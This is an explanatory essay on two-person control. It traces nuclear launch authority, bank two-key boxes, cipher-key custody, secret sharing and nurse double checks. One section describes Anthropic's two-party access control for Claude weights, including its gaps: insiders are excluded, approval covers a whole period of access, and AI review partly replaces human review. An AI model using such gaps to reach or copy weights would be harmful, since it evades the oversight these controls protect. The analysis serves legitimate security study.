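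Accounts differ on how far this authority extended. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the instructions as meant for use after an attack had killed both the President and the Vice President. Knight-Boyle's description is considerably wider, because a commander who decided there was no time to call might be acting while the President was alive, reachable and opposed to a launch. The commander who used the authority would also judge whether its conditions were met, and nobody else had to agree that time had run out.

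In January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in writing that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. Kennedy left in place the standing orders that allowed this. The following year he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe that would make approval from above physically necessary, even though the standing orders still granted some of that approval in advance.

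The most extreme version was a set of standing orders code-named Furtherance. From 1957 to 1968, according to Knight-Boyle, these provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whether or not China had taken part. The President's death or disappearance would have released the weapons, whereas under a binding authorization nothing happens if the approver is dead. A President who had merely lost contact would have had no way to object.

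In October 1968, every senior security adviser who discussed the orders with President Johnson recommended changing them substantially, and he agreed. The new orders required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, and other amendments removed parts of the automatic response. Johnson kept advance authority but removed some of the situations in which it could turn a limited attack, or a mistake, into a nuclear war.

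The case for giving authority in advance was serious. Blair (2014) reports that secret studies obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders. If nobody can fire without a living President's decision, an enemy has a strong reason to kill the President first. Advance authority removes that reason because the forces can still respond. The British letters serve the same purpose but limit the risk, because a commander may open the letter only after establishing that the government has gone, and the letter may contain an order not to fire.

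Later presidents cut back the advance authority, and the last formal grant seems to have ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons against certain attacks on the United States or Canada, after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Insisting on the President's decision had also become less risky, because the President was easier to reach. The United States now had satellites that could detect a missile launch almost at once, and aircraft that could take over if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground.

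The details of these policies are still largely secret, so nobody outside the government can say exactly how often a commander could have acted alone. Blair wrote in his 2008 letter that in many wartime scenarios, a lawful-looking launch order might have come from a military commander and not the President. The crews could not have told the difference, because the codes they checked did not show who had made the decision.

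### Nobody has to agree with the President

Presidents took the authority back for themselves alone. Under *sole authority*, only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The President needs nobody's agreement, so the order is valid even if every adviser objects. The National Security Council wrote sole authority into policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

The policy began as a way for the President to restrain the military, and it put no similar check on the President. Truman told his defence secretary in July 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

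The United States once needed another country's consent to use atomic weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it and Britain promised not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent, and Gower notes that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki required the British Prime Minister's approval. The agreement did not survive the American atomic energy law of 1946. In December 1950, after Truman had said publicly that he was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea, Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a written commitment to consult Britain. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Knight-Boyle describes how later agreements also avoided a binding commitment. In 1962, Britain and the United States promised to consult their NATO allies "if time permits", and the President would decide whether it did. Such consultation may change the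 President's mind, but a launch does not require it.

The codes protect against an impostor or a forged order, but no one at any step has the job of deciding whether a genuine order is a good one. The President uses a card, known as the biscuit, to prove their identity to a military command centre, and the centre uses further codes to prove to the crews that its message is genuine.

After the mishaps of Carter and Reagan, the card went missing for longer under President Clinton. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs for much of that administration, wrote in his memoirs that the codes were missing for months. The loss went unnoticed during that time, and Arms Control Wonk (2010) attributes it to a Clinton aide. As in the earlier mishaps, a stranger who found the card could not have launched anything with it. It is less clear whether the President could still have ordered a response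 promptly. If the card was the only quick way to prove his identity, the country spent months without anyone who could do so. If the command centre would have accepted some other proof, the card was less essential than its reputation suggests.

How much a decision lacks a second judgment depends on how it arises. Feaver distinguished cases where the military wakes up the President from cases where the President wakes up the military.

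| | Warning of an incoming attack | President raises the idea of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Military commanders, who report the attack and present options | The President |
| Approver | The President | The President |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Possibly hours or days |
| People who must independently judge that a strike is justified | The President | Nobody besides the President |

The President's authority is a check on the military when the military proposes using nuclear weapons and the President decides. When the President initiates the order, the same person requests and approves it, and the controls below the President still work as designed to carry it out.

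Officials who have worked in the system say this understates the protection. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a President cannot start a nuclear war just because he feels like it. Kehler called an unprovoked order "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Any strike must satisfy the law of armed conflict, which requires it to be militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and cause only proportionate harm. Military lawyers review the prepared options beforehand and would also review a new plan the President requested during a crisis.

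These are substantial safeguards, but they depend on people being willing to object. A lawyer who approved an option last year did not judge whether there would be a reason to use it today. An officer can refuse an order they think is illegal, but they would be setting their own legal opinion against the President's, and Knight-Boyle says the law on first use outside a declared war is ambiguous. The President does not have to overcome a lock or obtain a second code. In Lewis and Tertrais's terms, a President who gives an illegal order may well have the ability to get it carried out, despite lacking the authority to give it.

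### Would a second judgment cost too much?

The main argument for sole authority is speed. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so the United States keeps the option of *launch on warning*, which means firing them before the enemy's missiles land. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a House committee in March 2017 that the criteria for doing this are basically "driven by physics", the Federation of American Scientists reports. According to BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), the President might get a 30-second briefing and then have at most six minutes to deliberate. Requiring a second official's consent would mean finding, briefing and persuading that person in the same six minutes.

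Deterrence adds to the worry about time. Suppose, for illustration, that aides can reach any given official in time 95 times out of 100. Requiring two specific people, reachable independently, lowers the chance of a decision to about 90 in 100. It also gives an enemy a second person to kill and lets either person block a response by hesitating. The loss is much smaller if any one of several people can provide the second judgment. With three eligible officials, the chance of reaching the President and at least one of them is almost 95 in 100. That calculation doesn't hold if one attack cuts off all of them at once, and it doesn't account for whether they would agree.

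The third argument is that someone accountable to the public should make the decision. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the same House committee that the military constantly exercises the system to make sure only the President can authorize nuclear use, after consulting senior advisers. An officer with a veto over the President would undo the civilian control that Truman wanted.

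Critics answer that the argument from speed applies only to an incoming attack. BloombergQuint notes that a President considering a first strike could discuss it for hours or days, which is enough time to ask somebody else. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, credits the present procedure with important virtues but wants major changes to address two dangers: a President who tries to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and a President whom the procedure rushes into retaliating. A second approver would help with the first danger but could make the second worse by adding another person to the same hurried call.

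For retaliation, critics object to the deadline itself. The government cannot change how long a missile takes to arrive, but it can choose whether to respond before then. William Odom, a military aide on President Carter's National Security Council staff, advised dropping the option of launching under attack. One of his reasons, recorded in National Security Archive (2019), a collection on the policy's critics inside government, was that the explosions from the first American salvo could destroy American missiles sent in a later one. The government disregarded his advice. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush also warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch. A President can already choose to wait and see whether an attack is real. Some of the silo-based missiles may be destroyed by then, but submarines at sea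 would probably survive.

Requiring a cabinet member or a congressional leader to agree to a first strike would preserve civilian control, because no military officer would gain a veto. But the United States reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, including in defence of its allies, and an ally might trust that promise less if two people had to agree to keep it. Whether the protection outweighs that loss of trust depends on how likely one thinks a reckless President is, compared with an enemy attack prompted by the extra step. There have been too few cases to settle the question.

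Congress has rarely examined the authority to use nuclear weapons. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on it, the chairman said that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976. Knight-Boyle cites a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the President having sole authority.

Below the top of the chain of command, the nuclear powers are much less willing to rely on one person. In Britain, according to Gower, two authenticated operators handle a launch message at every stage after it leaves the Prime Minister.

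## How is two-person control built?

The British operators who pass on a launch message work under *two-person control*, an arrangement in which no one can reach an asset or perform an action alone. In *Two-Person Control*, a history published by the Sandia weapons laboratory, Pedersen (2017) found that businesses used it about a century before the Cold War missile crews to whom some security researchers trace the idea. The businesses wanted to protect valuables and to avoid blame when something went missing.

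### From safe-deposit boxes to missile silos

In 1855 a British railway company carried gold bound for Paris from London to the port of Folkestone in safes with two different locks. The company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves still did so, after an employee gave them a wax impression of the London key and they made their own impression of the Folkestone key, which they found in an unlocked cupboard. The arrangement may have been even weaker, because according to an account from 1859, three people each held both keys and could have opened the safes alone.

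American banks had a similar problem with safe-deposit boxes. Somebody entered a Pittsburgh company's vault and opened a customer's box with a key, and in 1878 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that the company had been careless. At night a thief would have needed separate keys for the vault and the box, but the vault stood open during business hours, so the box key was enough.

A committee of the American Bankers' Association complained in 1904 that attendants often handled both keys to a safe-deposit box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a customer's key, to have two people present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and to put each box back in front of its owner. The committee's main concern was liability. If a customer claimed that something was missing, the company needed to show that its staff could not have taken it.

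By 1914 the two-key safe deposit box was ordinary enough for a company to cite its design in court. Illinois wanted inheritance tax on the contents of a dead customer's box, and the National Safe Deposit Company argued that it could not open the box alone because that took "the joint act of the customer and the Company". The company lost the case, but its description fits a binding authorization, because each party held a key the other lacked and the box stayed shut unless both acted.

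Nobody knows exactly how the practice spread from there. Pedersen found no documents on its use outside finance between 1914 and 1962, when Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Pedersen theorizes that other industries copied the banks. That is plausible for casinos, which also keep cash in vaults, but the military could have had the idea independently. Today drug manufacturers require two authorized employees to enter a vault that holds ingredients such as opioids, and casinos have people from separate departments watch the money being counted.

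### What one person still cannot do

Pedersen examines each of these arrangements by asking what threatens the asset, how the safeguard counters that threat, and how the organization keeps its own people from being compromised. Safeguards may be engineered, like a second lock, or they may depend on people following a procedure. The difference matters because two arrangements that both involve two people can prevent quite different things.

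The simplest arrangement is to have two people present. The US Air Force marks "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, which nobody may enter alone. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the aim as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". But the second person's presence doesn't physically prevent such an act. That person has to notice it, recognize that it is wrong and intervene. The Air Force therefore requires both people to know the task well enough to detect a mistake or an unlawful act quickly.

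Airlines have sometimes required less of the second person. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps. American regulators already required two people in the cockpit at all times, but the person standing in for an absent pilot did not have to be a pilot. European pilots objected that such a rule could admit someone who had not been vetted as strictly as pilots and did not know how to fly. Late in 2016 the European regulator proposed letting each airline decide whether to require a second person.

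Two locks prevent more than a companion does, because one keyholder cannot open the container alone even if the other is not paying attention. But the locks require two keys, not two people, so anyone who gets both keys can open them one after the other, as the thieves did in 1855. Once the container is open, the locks do not limit what anyone does with the contents.

The Titan II missile's launch controls required two officers to turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. An officer who had stolen a colleague's key therefore still needed a second person in the room to launch, but the mechanism could not detect whether that person was acting under threat.

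*Split knowledge* means dividing a code so that no one person knows all of it. Sandia used it when resetting the codes of permissive action links. One person entered half of the new code, and a second person entered the other half. Neither could reveal the whole code, whether through carelessness, bribery or force, because neither knew it.

Computer administrators face the same problem, since one account may be able to change an entire system. Pedersen describes an experimental design by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh called ISE-T, short for "I See Everything Twice". Two administrators each make the same change on their own copy of the system, and the change takes effect only if the copies match. The second administrator therefore has to repeat the work, not just click "approve" on a colleague's. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door of their own choosing, no two users produced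 the same one, so ISE-T caught them all. It would not have caught two administrators who had agreed on a back door beforehand.

| Form | What one person cannot do | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present | Work unobserved, provided both obey the rule | A companion who leaves, or does not understand the task |
| Two locks with separate keyholders | Open the container with one key | Borrowing, stealing or copying the other key |
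| Distant keys turned together | Turn both keys in time, even while holding both | Any second person who will turn a key |
| Split code | Know or disclose the whole code | Learning or guessing the other part |
| Matching changes | Put a change into effect alone | A colleague who agrees to make the same change |

None of these forms protects against two people who collude, so organizations also try to choose reliable people. Nineteenth-century banks promised honest and careful clerks. Modern employers check criminal records, debts and sometimes mental health, and people who work with American nuclear weapons must belong to a formal reliability programme.

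The evidence for some of these checks is thin. A representative of TransUnion, a company that sells credit reports, told Oregon legislators in 2010 that it had no research linking people's credit reports to their likelihood of committing fraud. Checks can also lapse after hiring. Pedersen cites a study in which security managers at drug manufacturers relied on employees' fear of losing their professional licences to keep them honest.

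Screening for honesty also does little to prevent coercion. In December 2004, criminals held the families of two Belfast bank officials hostage and forced the officials, who both had vault keys, to help steal £26.5 million. The more devoted a keyholder is to their family, the better such a threat works. Pedersen found no historical safeguard aimed at this kind of pressure.

### Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys

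Military forces apply two-person control to the keys of their cipher machines as well as to weapons. Copying a key, unlike stealing an object, leaves nothing missing, so the enemy may read messages for years before anyone notices.

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling such keys to the Soviet Union in 1968. The person in charge of a key had 72 hours to destroy it after it expired, and Walker copied the cards first. He retired from the Navy in 1976, but Jerry Whitworth, a colleague he had recruited, went on copying keys for him. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. A Soviet defector claimed that the keys had let the KGB read over a million messages, while a Russian source said in 1994 that only 25 people had worked on them and their daily output was low.

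The Pentagon relaxed its controls on cryptographic material during Walker's years as a spy. Until 1975, according to *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, a commission's 1985 report on defence security, people who handled such material needed a special authorization. The Pentagon dropped this requirement when it covered hundreds of thousands of employees and its benefits seemed too small to justify the paperwork. The commission recommended restoring it for a smaller group, who would have to agree to take a polygraph test if asked. It also recommended a reliability programme for especially sensitive posts, modelled on the nuclear one.

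Those proposals concerned who could be trusted with the keys. In 1988, because of the Walker case, officials also decided to emphasize two-person control more, so that security would depend less on trusting any one custodian. A national instruction, "Control of Top Secret Keying Material", followed on 2 May 1989, according to STIG Viewer, a catalogue of security requirements.

The military calls this arrangement *two-person integrity*. *Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, requires two authorized people to be present the whole time anyone handles keys. The containers have two combination locks, and the cipher equipment sits behind a physical barrier with two locking devices. No one may hold both combinations or both keys. The locks prevent one person from reaching the material alone, but once the container is open, protection depends on two people staying in the room and watching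 each other. The US Air Force has applied the arrangement to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them, and the US Army's communications security manual, *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), still has a section on it.

Walker would have found it very hard to copy key cards before destroying them if an honest colleague had been watching. He would have needed an accomplice on the same shift. That would have been a serious obstacle, but perhaps one he could have overcome, since he recruited Whitworth, his brother and his son. The case also added to the pressure for electronic keying, which reduces the need for paper keys that a custodian can copy.

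### Dividing a secret so that one part reveals nothing

Splitting a code in half between two people protects it less than it seems to, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try. Both halves are also needed, so the code is lost if either holder dies or loses their half.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a way around both problems in 1979. In *threshold secret sharing*, the owner of a secret divides it into shares and decides how many are needed to recover it. Any group with that many shares can work out the secret, and a group with fewer learns nothing about it.

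The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose that the secret is the number 5 and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the two numbers to define a line:

y = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each person receives its value at a different point.

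| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 11 |
| Third | 3 | 14 |

If the first two holders meet, they see that the line rises by 3 between x = 1 and x = 2. They subtract 3 from 8, the value at x = 1, to get the secret, 5. The first and third holders see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 5 too. The second and third holders can do the same, so the group can lose any one share and still recover the secret.

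The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 5, the slope would be 3. If it were 10, the slope would be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so the holder has no reason to prefer one secret over another. The scheme needs remainders because, with ordinary whole numbers and no negative slopes, a share of 8 would show that the secret was no greater than 8.

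A real system uses a number far larger than 17, since anyone can guess among 17 possibilities. To require three shares, the owner uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use curves that take more points. A higher threshold makes the secret harder to steal but also makes it more likely that the owner will be unable to recover it.

The scheme requires two shares, but it cannot ensure that two people take part. Someone who steals two of the three shares can recover the secret alone, just as someone with both keys can open a safe-deposit box. The person who divides the secret knows all of it, and whoever recombines it can keep a copy. Pedersen describes later research on a method that does not require the original data to exist in one place before it is shared.

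One public use of secret sharing is to protect the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address it receives is genuine, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, uses this key at formal gatherings called key ceremonies.

ICANN has also prepared for a disaster by dividing a recovery key among volunteers from around the world. Each holds a smartcard with one share, and recovery takes at least five shares. These volunteers are some of ICANN's "trusted community representatives", who numbered 21 in 2010, with 13 backups. Locked safes, identity checks and a secure room provide further protection. Bringing five people together from different countries would be too slow for a missile crew, but it is acceptable for a key that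 ICANN hopes never to need. The distance also makes it harder for anyone to bribe or threaten enough of them.

### Who can reach an AI model's weights?

A model's *weights* are the AI developer's closest equivalent to the gold in the vault. They are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. Someone can copy them and leave the originals in place, as Walker did with keys, then run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

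Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access to the weights of its Claude models. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter account of the same measures, lists this control among more than 100 that protect the weights.

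Software enforces the sequence. As Anthropic describes it, an employee whose request gets no answer does not get access, so the second party's decision is a binding authorization. Because a security key is also required, a stolen password is not enough to get in, and the expiry date keeps one approval from becoming permanent access. The second party decides at the time of the request, so nobody can collect approvals in advance.

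But software cannot make the second party think carefully about the reason. The approval also covers a period of access, not each action the employee takes during it. In this respect the control is more like the two locks on a safe-deposit box than two-person integrity, which requires two people to be present constantly. Anthropic does monitor access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It hopes eventually to set the limit so low that a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before somebody noticed.

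Anthropic expects these measures to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. Its commitment excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term that includes anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The people who use the two-party control therefore fall into the excluded group. The control may well deter a dishonest employee among them, but Anthropic claims only that it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

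The access software must also be tamper-proof, as Anderson's panel required of such mechanisms. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature that identifies its author. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. To the extent that Claude's review replaces a colleague's, the second party to that change is no longer a person.

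Other parts of the arrangement depend on policy. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general, and controls may not apply where these exist. Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including approval for access to deployed models. An agreement imposes that requirement, whereas Anthropic's own system withholds access until a second party approves. Participants in an online discussion, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disagreed about whether the company's commitment covers theft by a cloud provider acting with the support of its own executives.

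## How much protection does a second person add?

Anthropic's second party, a bank's second keyholder and a missile crew's second officer are there because two people should stop more improper actions than one would. How many more depends on how often both people fail on the same occasion.

### Why independence matters more than headcount

Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach a system, and one approver misses 10 percent of them, letting 1,000 through. If a second approver examines those 1,000 without knowing what the first decided, and also misses 10 percent, 100 requests get past both, or 1 percent of the total.

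If the second approver sees the first one's decision and simply follows it half the time, 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests that the first approver passed get through without a second review. The second approver examines the other 500 and misses 50. In total, 550 harmful requests get through, or 5.5 percent, more than five times as many as when the two worked separately.

The same steps give a general formula. If each person misses a share m when working alone, and the second follows the first in a share c of cases, the share that both miss is

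m × (c + (1 − c) × m)

With m = 0.1 and c = 0.5, this comes to 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.055. If the second person always follows the first, c is 1 and the formula gives m, so the pair does no better than one person.

Adding approvers makes up for copying, but only slowly. If every later approver copies the earlier decision half the time, each one cuts the remaining misses to 55 percent of what they were, whereas an independent approver would cut them to 10 percent. Three such approvers would together miss about 3 percent, and it would take five to miss less than the 1 percent that two independent approvers would miss.

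Adding a second approver also blocks more sound requests. If each of two approvers independently refuses one sound request in a hundred, requiring both to approve will block almost two in a hundred.

### What happens when two nurses check a dose

Hospitals offer the best evidence on how real pairs compare with this arithmetic, because many have for decades required two nurses to check certain medicines. In an *independent* double check, each nurse works through the order and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a *primed* check, the second nurse hears the first's answer before checking. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

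In 2016 a team led by Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children at a hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses did independent checks on 36 of the 3,563, or 1 percent. They did primed checks on 3,296 and an incomplete check or none on the other 231.

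The primed checks made no measurable difference. The team counted about 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses had checked and 71 when they had not, where an error meant any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison is imperfect because nurses were not randomly assigned to skip a check, and they knew they were being observed. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to judge their effect.

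The result was different for medicines that one nurse could give alone. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of those 1,577 doses, and the checked doses had fewer errors, about 29 per 100 compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The nurses who asked may have had a particular doubt, which gave their colleague something to look for, or they may have been more careful than the others.

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks directly in a randomized trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026. Each of 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines under both single checking and independent double checking, in simulations where the researchers had planted errors.

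| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |

Overall, double-checking cut the share of missed errors from 33.7 percent to 22.3 percent. If the two checks had been statistically independent, and each as good as a single check, they would have missed only about 11 percent (0.337 × 0.337). The second nurse therefore provided roughly half the improvement expected from independent checks. The formula above gives almost the same result, 22.5 percent, for a second person who copies the first person half the time.

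But these nurses had to check separately, so copying is not the likely reason. Some planted errors were probably harder for everyone to see, so two nurses would tend to miss the same ones. The researchers also found *social loafing*, where people put less effort into a shared task. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. The small drop for them in the table could be chance, but loafing may be why double-checking didn't help them.

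In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) calls for hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She estimates that Australian hospitals spend about $5 million a day on double checks. She also writes that nurses in the trial were 10 percent less likely to spot an error when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure must refer to each nurse's own performance, since pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone.

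*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) studied an American hospital unit that stopped requiring independent double checks, comparing outcomes over 40 months and almost 38,000 doses of high-risk medicines. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter that summarized the results, the double checks had not reduced the rate of medication errors, the length of hospital stays or the number of deaths. Each double check took 9.7 minutes, while a single check took less than two. The study compared two periods in one unit, so other changes could have hidden a benefit, and the nurses may not have checked independently even when the policy required it.

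Results were more encouraging in an earlier trial, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency. All of the pairs caught a wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of nurses checking alone. Only 33 percent of the pairs caught a wrong weight-based dose, compared with 9 percent of nurses checking alone.

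Researchers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review of 13 studies, concluded that there was not enough evidence that two checkers work better than one. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that good studies were scarce and that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. The 2026 trial supports ISMP on the narrow point that an independent check can catch more errors. It supports the critics on the time required, because each set of medicines took about five minutes longer, and on their doubt that a busy ward would do the checks as designed.

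### Why independent checks turn into primed ones

The Sydney nurses departed from a clear policy 99 percent of the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, looked for the reasons in 14 studies. Nurses could not find a free colleague, or somebody interrupted them, or they knew the medicine well and thought the check unnecessary. Junior nurses were reluctant to question a senior colleague's work. In one British hospital, nurses completed most steps of the double check more than 90 percent of the time but calculated the dose independently less than a third of the time. That step takes the most thought, so a second person would be most useful there.

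Training alone could not make up for a shortage of staff at a neonatal unit in Malaysia. The unit gave its nurses lectures, feedback and a standard procedure, but a year later the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation had fallen from 79.3 percent to 4.7 percent. Nurses had trouble finding a colleague to do the check and did not like to interrupt busy ones. An American imaging service did much better by adding the check to a pause that staff already took before each procedure. The share of infusion pump settings verified by two people rose from zero to 90 percent, and the checks caught four programming errors before any reached a patient.

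Two people can also carry out a check together and both miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step without noticing the error.

Having two people check independently solves only part of the problem. ISMP distinguishes an individual's own mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as confusing two drugs with nearly identical labels. A colleague working separately will rarely make the same arithmetic slip, but may well misread the same label.

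Suppose half of the 10 percent that each approver misses are requests so misleading that nobody could catch them. Two approvers who never speak will both miss all of these, or 5 percent of the total. They will also both miss about a quarter of a percent of the rest by coincidence. Together they miss about 5.3 percent, which is nearly as bad as copying half the time. Several approvers looking at the same misleading screen would have this problem.

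It helps to tell the second person what to look for. In a simulation that the institute cites, nurses using a general checklist caught 15 percent of the cases in which a medicine was meant for a different patient. When the checklist included verifying the patient's identity, they caught 80 percent. This instruction helped far more than adding another person would have, since even six fully independent people who each catch 15 percent would together catch only about 62 percent.

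### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could leave the sites less secure, and gave three reasons. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his article at length.

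His first reason is that one failure can take out every safeguard at once, which engineers call a *common-mode error*. Sagan illustrated this with jet engines, assuming that 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine failed on one flight in a hundred, far more often than real engines do, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 1 percent of flights. With two engines, the figure would fall to 0.8 percent, because the second can usually keep the aircraft up. With three, it would rise to about 1.2 percent, because the third engine is hardly ever needed but could also start a fire. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines.

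He also argued that people, unlike engines, know about their backups and may relax because of them. He called this "social shirking", and the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial seem to have done it.

The third danger is that a safeguard encourages people to take more risk. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and the second was a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the booster wanted to postpone because of the cold. A NASA official reminded them of the second ring, and all four changed their minds. But the cold had stiffened both rings. Other accounts place more emphasis on pressure to keep to the schedule, or on NASA's habit of accepting risks that had not yet caused an accident. Still, an approver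 could easily reason as those managers did and approve a doubtful request because somebody else would also review it.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepted that guards affect one another but did not think Sagan had shown that adding them was a mistake. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he pointed out that the result depends on how strongly people shirk, which nobody had measured. Sagan's model started with one guard who was 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead reduced effectiveness by a fixed proportion for each added guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

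| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's, but the models give different results for more than two guards. Bunn thought the collapse to zero implausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't see it happen. He recommended settling the matter with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real facilities.

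Bunn also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A larger force also has enough people to put two on every critical task. But he also noted drawbacks that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that hires in a hurry may do weaker background checks, and one that makes its existing guards work longer hours will tire them.

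Later work has not resolved the dispute. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal, apparently Sagan's, had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished linked failures in which one causes the next from those in which something outside causes both. Keeping two checkers apart prevents the first kind when it stops one checker from priming the other, but it does not prevent the second kind when a confusing label misleads both.

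Sagan's argument applies less strongly to approvers than to guards. A guard can often reach what they are guarding, so each new guard is another person who might steal it, whereas a dishonest approver under a two-person rule cannot act alone. But an approver can be just as lazy or overconfident as a guard, so shirking and risk-taking remain a problem.

### Which threats does a second person stop?

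A second person helps most against honest mistakes. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* describes a randomized trial, with 1,680 patients in six hospitals, in which pairs of emergency physicians systematically cross-checked each other's decisions. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports that adverse events fell significantly. Most of the fall was in near misses, so the evidence that cross-checking prevents injuries is weaker.

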